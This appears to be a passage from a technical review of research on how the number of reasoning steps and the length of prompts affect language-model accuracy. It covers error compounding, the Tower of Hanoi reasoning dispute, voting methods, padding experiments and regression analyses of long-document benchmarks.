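Matching on length can also change what a measure of structure means. Willkomm and colleagues measure a phrase's depth by the number of nested steps needed to build it, and they count putting one word after another as a step. Depth and length correlate at 0.90 in their training data. Among six-token inputs, the transformer's accuracy rose from 58% at depth three to 99% at depth six. The deepest of these inputs were mostly plain lists of colour words, while the shallow ones contained many function words.

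## When a problem needs more steps, is it harder or only longer?

A model can fail on a problem with more steps even if none of the steps is harder, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Current language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so even a tiny error rate per step can matter.

Suppose a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the answer. Then

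P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

With p = 0.999, the model completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 1,023 steps about 36% of the time. Solving for n gives the longest task on which the model still succeeds with probability s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model has even odds of completing a task of 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and about 6,930 at 0.9999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that an improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

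This effect looks dramatic in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The table shows the predicted success rate of a model that gets each move right with probability 0.999.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
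|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, because the player has to move the smaller stack twice. Accuracy plotted against the number of disks therefore seems to collapse, even though no single move has become harder.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

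Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported such a collapse in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. Most results come from 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

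They argued that this was more than an accumulation of slips. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised several objections, including the pⁿ argument. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, an answer of 10,000 tokens is perfect less than 37% of the time. At 0.999, this falls to less than 0.005%.

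Another objection was that long solutions exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, solving the Tower of Hanoi takes some 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13, more than the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. The first version of Lawsen's comment estimated that models would reach the limit with far fewer disks, because it assumed that they repeat the whole list of moves at every step. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the limit. He suggests that models cut their answers short anyway, and cites one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

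The clearest error was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution, and counted every answer as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms this. A puzzle with N pairs and k seats has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

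Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. This shows that the models could write the algorithm, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could work through the moves themselves.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks. They replied that models already failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and that on Tower of Hanoi the first mistake typically came around move 100 of about 1,000. The output limit therefore cannot have caused those failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports this, since no answer in its Tower of Hanoi tests reached the 30,000-token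 limit.

However, an early first mistake is consistent with the pⁿ model. If each move has a 1% chance of error, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, no matter how long the puzzle is.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely next token. The model still failed at eight disks, so they concluded that random sampling of long answers did not cause the failure. But the puzzle has only one starting position for each number of disks, so R1 should give nearly the same answer every time at temperature zero. With sampling, it solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, so it is not surprising that that answer was wrong.

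That 18.2% also gives a rough test of the pⁿ model. Under that model, it implies that R1 got each move right with probability 0.9933. R1 should then solve the nine-disk puzzle 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts, and Shojaee and colleagues did report a collapse at nine disks.

Other results do not fit a constant error rate per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the pⁿ model predicts 66% with eight disks, but its accuracy there was close to zero. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks should not affect accuracy over the first 50 moves.

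The number of moves cannot explain the differences between puzzles. The models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves, but failed River Crossing puzzles that took 11, often making an error by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer online. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a study of the same four puzzles, lists three properties that limit what a model can learn: solution length, the number of possible moves, and how local the effects of each move are.

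### When errors are not independent

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied the number of moves while keeping the puzzle the same size. They always used 10 disks but asked for only the first c moves, and they supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. They numbered the disks in random order so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, so the collapse does not require a larger puzzle.

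The pⁿ formula fitted their data poorly. They propose that attention lets in a little noise from irrelevant tokens, that this noise builds up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the noise crosses a threshold. Because the tokens in these tasks are so alike, the errors tend to add up instead of cancelling out. Their formula for accuracy is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

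Here c is the task's length, r is the amount of noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this with pⁿ when both give 50% at 100 steps.

| Steps | pⁿ | Accumulated noise, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
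| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accumulated noise hardly affects accuracy on short tasks, but as tasks get longer, accuracy drops faster than under pⁿ, so small errors alone can cause a sudden collapse. This pattern is closer to the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did almost perfectly at 31 moves and failed at 255.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, arithmetic and reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt required a particular method, the formula fitted again.

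A good fit is only modest evidence for the noise explanation, since the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task. A version with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well, though its values of q are harder to interpret. A multiplication experiment gives more direct support. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place in the number, which should make it easier to attend to the right digit. With the labels, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro without them, although the labels made the working longer.

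These tasks are all very repetitive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines on long tasks in general.

### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge and varies only in its number of turns. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

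The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families that answered directly, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the share of error-free runs to fall below half. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do a single turn.

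Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the conversation went on. The cause could have been the conversation's growing length or the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

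Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy in all of these models, even the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

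Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption behind pⁿ, but it cannot lower a score that requires every step to be right, because the first mistake already fails the task. Before that mistake, the history contains no errors, so only its growing length can reduce accuracy.

If a model becomes less accurate after its first mistake, its average accuracy on late steps underestimates p, the chance that it gets a step right when it has made no earlier mistakes. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right until its first mistake and 80% afterwards. The chance that it gets the first 50 steps right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At step 51, its average accuracy is 0.61 × 99 + 0.39 × 80, or about 91.5%. A researcher who used that figure as p would predict a 1% chance of 50 perfect steps instead of 61%.

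Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the conversation also helped models that did not reason. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, because the checking used up tokens and led to new mistakes.

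Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, involved something similar. They note that which step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

In another experiment, models received all the words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words at which a model was right at least 80% of the time. Models that answered directly reached six words at most. The table shows results for four reasoning models from 2025, with the accuracy per step that the pⁿ formula implies.

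| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the implied difference in their accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points. A model can in principle add many numbers in parallel, so these may not all be separate steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found that models could handle much longer chains when they wrote out their reasoning.

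### Some steps are harder than others

Researchers can test whether the steps are hard by giving a model the correct position and asking for a single move. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, with the solution strategy in the prompt. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. A puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour takes 255 moves, the same number as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

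Adding disks to Tower of Hanoi mostly just adds moves, while adding checkers to Checkers Jumping also introduces harder moves. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few went wrong more than half the time. This happened for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers a side, and for the newer GPT-5.2 with 15.

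This happened because the models usually chose the right move but then miscopied the board, dropping or adding a checker in a long row of the same colour. Disks have different numbers, so they are easier to keep track of. Larger Checkers Jumping puzzles need more steps, and their longer rows also make the output for each step longer. Zhou and colleagues' transformers had similar trouble copying strings with repeated symbols.

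The difference matters for voting, a common way to reduce errors. A program asks for the same step repeatedly and accepts the first answer to get three votes ahead of any other. If there are only two candidate answers and the votes are independent, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³)

If each attempt at a step has a probability p = 0.999 of being correct, voting until one answer has a set lead cuts the error rate per step from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a billion, so a million steps would succeed about 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.4, voting lowers the chance of the right answer to 23%, and requiring a larger lead would lower it further.

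Voting works well on Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives each move to a separate model call and combines voting with a filter for suspicious answers. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A few months earlier, models that had to give the whole solution in a single answer had failed on far shorter versions.

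On Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that voting soon stopped helping. Their method, LEAD, starts with a vote. If the answers differ, it asks the model to write eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, then combines the overlapping predictions. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
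|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

With LEAD, o4-mini still solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 a side, which take 323 moves. But at 13 checkers a side, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle with LEAD, compared with 460,000 when it gave one answer per move.

The difficulty of a step also depends on where the model starts. In the puzzle with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right only 50% of the time when it started from the position just before it, but 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. The hardest moves also differed considerably between models, so a move's difficulty depends on the model too.

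These results come from open models or models run at low reasoning effort, so they do not show the limits of the strongest current models. Sharp declines are nevertheless common in studies of long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine puzzles and attributes the collapse on Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound until a model no longer tracks the position correctly.

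Recent models show the same compounding on computer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides tasks into segments and measures what share of the runs that reach each segment also pass it. The typical rate was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments, these rates multiply to about 47% and 16%. Multiplying them doesn't require assuming that the segments are independent, because each rate counts only runs that passed the earlier segments.

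The tasks also seem to differ in difficulty. All six models in the comparison passed at least 17% of the time, and the best two passed 47% and 44%. If every task were equally hard and failures were pure chance, all six models would fail together on at most 14% of the tasks. They actually failed together on 29 of the 90 tasks that all six attempted, or 32%.

### Long reasoning in short segments

Solving a Sudoku can take a lot of reasoning even when each part stays short. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to imitate a standard search program. The program fills in the cell with the fewest options, guesses if it has to, and goes back when a guess leads to a contradiction. A difficult Sudoku takes many more steps than an easy one, but the steps are of the same kind.

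In the segmented version, the model writes 512 tokens of working, then summarises the current state of the search and continues from that summary alone. A 12-layer model of this kind, trained only on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens (eight segments), solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles.

It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between 1 million and 9 million tokens, roughly 240 to 2,200 times the longest working in its training data. By the pⁿ formula, a 92% success rate over a million tokens requires an average of at most about one fatal error per 12 million tokens.

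Six layers were enough for the segmented method to work well. But a six-layer model that kept all its working in view did badly, even on puzzles whose working was well within the maximum of 16,384 tokens it was trained on. Eight layers fixed this, so long unsegmented reasoning is possible with a larger model. More precise arithmetic inside the model made almost no difference.

Splitting the search into segments works for Sudoku because the search state stays about the same size however long the search runs. The thousandth segment therefore looks much like the segments in the training data, and the model never has to generalise to a longer one. The same is true of Tower of Hanoi when each model call receives only the current position. A problem whose summaries keep growing, such as a proof that uses more and more earlier results, would not have this advantage.

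## How much does length explain in current large language models?

Estimates of how much length lowers a large language model's performance range from 85 percentage points to almost nothing. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers hold constant as length changes. Some add irrelevant text around a fixed problem, which lengthens the prompt without adding steps to the problem. Others use questions about real documents and adjust for length statistically, or only check whether models fail more often on longer problems.

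### The same problem in a longer prompt

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, created 300 true/false questions that each depend on two facts. One question is whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton, given that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. They added irrelevant text until the prompts reached about 3,000 tokens, well within the models' limits. The average accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B fell from 92% to 68%.

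Irrelevant text might lower accuracy by distracting a model or by making the relevant facts harder to find. Levy and colleagues therefore also padded prompts with copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so that there was no irrelevant text to search through. Accuracy still fell as prompts grew longer, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text. They had expected passages from books to be easier to ignore than paragraphs from similar questions, but in most models the book passages lowered accuracy more.

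Longer prompts also changed how the models failed. The models more often replied that the text gave too little information, and some answered "false" increasingly often, although half the correct answers were "true". When they wrote out their reasoning, they left out a key fact more often, and wrong answers were more common when a key fact was missing. A model might therefore fail because it can't find the facts or because it can't use them.

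In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from failures of retrieval. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put padding between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite both, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97% of the problems exactly, both without padding and with 30,000 tokens of essays as padding. Yet the essays lowered its accuracy on those problems from 63% to 39%.

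The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of padding. In the last column, the model can attend only to the evidence and the question, not the padding, but the question keeps its position after the 30,000 tokens.

| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays in between | Spaces in between | Spaces before the evidence | Blocked padding in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 of 50 listed numbers | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
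| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length hurts performance even without distraction. The distance between evidence and question matters too. With the same number of spaces, putting the evidence right before the question reduced the performance drop from 48 points to 20 on the adding task and from 32 to 18 on programming.

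Retrieval was worse on some tasks than on MMLU. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama's rate of exact recitation fell by 17 points on the adding task, and the rate for Mistral-7B, the other open model, fell by 29 points on MMLU. More importantly, a model that can recite the evidence when asked may still fail to use it when answering directly. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence, then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only the recited text. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored with no padding.

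Larger commercial models usually lost less. When the padding was spaces, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 11 on programming and gained 6 to 9 on GSM8K. A version of Claude Sonnet lost 6 points on GSM8K but 68 on MMLU, and Du and colleagues do not explain the gap. They ran each experiment once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

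### Is padding a fair test of length?

Thousands of consecutive spaces are an unusual input, and so is a long gap that the model cannot attend to. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) argues that the blocked-padding test measures the effect of this gap, which does not occur in training, rather than the effect of length. Liu reproduced the loss on MMLU with two other open models, then compared blocked padding with the same padding left visible.

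The comparison used a simple search task in which each prompt contained one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and ended by asking for the code. With about 32,000 tokens of this padding visible, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu blocked attention to the padding, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%, even though there was less text to distract the model.

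A smaller test on MMLU suggests that spaces are also a poor choice of padding. The same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% when that text was blocked, and 36.0% when spaces replaced it. Much of the loss that Du and colleagues measured with spaces and blocked padding could therefore come from the unusual input. But Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so ordinary text might still lower scores at 30,000. The question is also open for reasoning tasks, where Levy and colleagues found losses with ordinary prose at only 3,000 tokens.

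Liu attributes most failures in the search task to competing statements. When the padding consisted of other secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 11% to 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Almost all of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five small models in the study scored 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one.

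These figures probably overstate how much competition matters in ordinary use. If a prompt gives two codes for the river without marking either as correct, a careful human reader could only guess. Secret codes for other things, which leave the question answerable, had very little effect, although Liu could measure this only up to about 2,000 tokens. The results do show that one contradictory sentence can do more harm than 30,000 tokens of neutral text.

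### Longer prompts, shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text can also shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled "old data", before each problem. The table shows results on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
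|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

All five models reasoned less and scored lower, though Gemini's loss of 2.5 points amounts to only ten problems and could be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points, while Gemini's accuracy did not change.

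The loss also depends on how hard the problem is. Rodionov and colleagues had Gemma and gpt-oss-120b attempt 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each with and without the plays. They grouped the problems by difficulty, measured by how often the model solved them without the plays. Most of the loss fell on the medium and hard problems, so a benchmark of easy problems could make it seem that a model handles long prompts well.

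The models mainly cut the checking that follows a first answer. When irrelevant text preceded easier mathematics problems, an older model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner but wrote 36% less after it. In another test, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed its last 64 tokens and let the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when the prompt held only the problem and in 46% when the prompt also held 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning up to the cut was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompt.

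Shorter reasoning probably explains part of the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning that models had written after the plays, telling them to check everything again. When they also removed the plays before the model continued, Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 71.8%, almost the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. With the plays still in the prompt, it rose only to 68.3%. Qwen3.5-27B gained less than 2 points either way and stayed well below its original 74.5%.

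In another experiment, Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples with irrelevant text in the prompt. Before the fine-tuning, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%. Afterwards, its reasoning was almost as long with the Shakespeare as without, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Most of the loss therefore remained even with reasoning of nearly normal length.

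How much a model shortens its reasoning depends on more than the amount of added text. On GPQA-Diamond, one earlier exchange about an unrelated question shortened the reasoning of four of the five models more than adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays did. On the olympiad problems, the plays shortened it more for every model. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and their proofs made little difference to the two models Rodionov and colleagues tested this way.

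### Real documents, adjusted for length

Padding experiments use artificial prompts. In real documents, the relevant passages vary in length and in how far apart they are, and a question may take one or several steps to answer. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measured these properties in LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources. Its documents are 32,000 to 256,000 tokens long and include novels, financial reports, scientific papers and chat histories.

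They define three properties besides length:

- Evidence scope is the share of the document's tokens that belong to the evidence.
- Evidence dispersion is the share of the remaining tokens that lie between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Reasoning depth is the largest number of steps in a row that depend on one another, counting the step of looking up a fact.

If a 100,000-token document contains two 500-token passages of evidence, the scope is 1%. The dispersion is 0.1 if 9,900 of the other 99,000 tokens lie between the passages, and 0.9 if 89,100 do. To find out which of two films came out first, a model has to look up both release dates and compare them. This has a depth of two rather than three, because neither lookup depends on the other.

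Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, and averaged three answers from each model to each question. They then fitted a regression:

expected score = σ(α(source) + α(model) + β₁ × length + β₂ × scope + β₃ × dispersion + β₄ × depth)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. The two α terms allow for some sources being harder and some models being better than others. Without the source term, the estimated effect of length would include differences in source difficulty if the harder sources also had longer documents. Each property enters as a logarithm, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient for length is −0.11, so an increase of one standard deviation in log length lowers an expected score of 85% to about 83.5%.

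The table shows how the predicted score changes when one property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source while the others stay fixed.

| Property | Change, all 17 sources | 95% confidence interval | Change, nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 points | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 points |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 points | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 points |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 points | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 points |
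| Reasoning depth | −1.60 points | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 points |

The last column covers only the nine sources in which depth differs between the two percentiles. In the other eight, depth is the same at both, so they add zeros to its average effect. Where depth varies, it has the largest estimated effect of the four. This estimate may still be too low, because an AI model estimated the depths and a second model agreed with it on only 66% of the questions. Random errors in a measured property usually make its effect look smaller.

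The estimate for length includes more than the effect of irrelevant text. Scope is a share of the document, so if the document doubles in length and its scope stays fixed, the amount of evidence doubles too. With L for length and S for the number of evidence tokens, log scope = log S − log L. If b and c are the coefficients of log length and log scope, then

b log L + c (log S − log L) = (b − c) log L + c log S

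With the amount of evidence held fixed, the coefficient for length is therefore b − c, which is less negative than b because c is negative. Under this model, adding text without adding evidence, as in the padding experiments, would lower the score by less than the 1.66 points in the table.

Qin and colleagues also asked whether length matters more for some questions. They added a term γ × length × dispersion to the regression, which makes the slope for length β₁ + γ × dispersion. The estimated γ is negative, so length lowers scores more when the evidence is scattered. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length lowered the predicted score by 1.13 points when dispersion was low and by 2.01 points when it was high. The same change in length lowered it by 0.75 points when scope was low and by 1.64 points when scope was high. Depth showed a similar pattern, but the difference could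 be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues call the decline with scattered evidence sharp, which seems too strong for two points. Even so, a longer document raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's predicted score by 0.64 points when the evidence was close together and lowered it by 0.85 when it was scattered. An average over both kinds of question would suggest that length hardly affects this model.

Length also does little to predict which questions a model will get wrong. Predictions based on the source and the model had 5.77% less error on new questions than always guessing the average score. Adding length increased the reduction to 5.83%, and adding the other three properties increased it to 6.38%. Most of the variation must come from factors that none of the four properties measure. But the benchmark has no documents below 32,000 tokens, so it could miss a drop in performance at shorter lengths. In the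 padding experiments, much of the drop came within the first 7,500 tokens.

Depth can matter far more when it varies over a wider range. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gives models a long list of scientific papers with their references and asks whether a chain of citations connects two of them. It can set the depth of the question separately from the length of the prompt. With chains of 16 or 32 papers, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing and mostly answered "no", although the prompt contained every citation they needed.

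*ProgramDistill* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that repair software. Tasks that require more repairs in sequence also have longer prompts, so length could explain the lower scores on these tasks. But scores still fell as the number of repairs grew when runs with similar average prompt lengths were compared, which is a simple form of bucketing. Prompt length increased mostly over the first four levels of depth, while scores kept falling after that.

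### Problems that happen to be longer

Problem length varies in most benchmarks but isn't experimentally controlled. *Too long; didn't solve* examines 607 new mathematics problems written by researchers and olympiad medallists. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b each attempted every problem five times. GPT-5 failed 42% of the time, and the other models failed 68% to 86% of the time.

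Longer problems had higher failure rates. The rank correlation between failure rate and length was 0.28 for the number of words in the problem and 0.32 for the number in the human-written solution. Squaring these correlations shows that length accounts for about 8% and 10% of the variation in how the problems rank by failure rate. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, a problem with twice as many words had a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

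The models never saw the written solutions, so a solution's length cannot have caused their failures directly. Solution length is a rough sign of how much work a problem takes, and errors can accumulate over a longer calculation, but it also depends on the author's style and choice of method. The length of the problem statement could affect a model directly, but a longer statement may also contain more conditions to satisfy.

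The correlations are harder to interpret because of how the problems were chosen. Each problem was tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and was rejected or revised if the models did not fail it. This screening can make length look less important than it is, because a short problem will usually be accepted only if it is hard for some other reason.

Suppose half of all candidate problems are long, and half of the problems of each length contain a trick. A model fails on 10% of short problems without a trick, 50% of short problems with one, 50% of long problems without one, and 90% of long problems with one. Length therefore adds 40 percentage points to the failure rate, with or without a trick. The benchmark then includes only the problems that the model fails.

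| | Short problems | Long problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before screening | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Share with a trick after screening | 83% | 64% | |
| Failure rate of a second, equally good model after screening | 43% | 76% | 32 points |

Screening narrows the gap from 40 points to 32, even though length has the same effect on every problem. Revision could widen it. If authors made their easier problems harder by adding conditions and steps, they also made them longer, so length would be more closely correlated with difficulty than in ordinary problems. Nobody can tell from the final 607 problems which effect was larger.

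A correlation with length in uncontrolled data can even disappear once researchers compare cases that differ only in length. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.25. The longer attempts tended to be the harder ones, on which the model made more mistakes anyway. Among attempts that followed the same plan and differed only in how long they took to write it out, the correlation was about zero.

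### Which results show that length is the cause?

The padding experiments give the most direct evidence of cause, because the same model attempts the same problem with and without the added text. But they measure the effect of the particular text added, and neutral words, spaces and contradictory statements have very different effects. A loss that occurs with every kind of ordinary text would be better evidence that length itself is responsible. The large losses with 30,000 tokens also come mostly from small open models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models.

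The LURCH regression covers newer models and more natural documents, but it can adjust only for measured properties. If longer documents also had vaguer wording, for example, the regression would count the effect of the wording as an effect of length. Qin and colleagues describe their results as associations and suggest a follow-up that changes the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed. The correlations for the 607 mathematics problems are even weaker evidence because they don't adjust for the number of reasoning steps or the topic.

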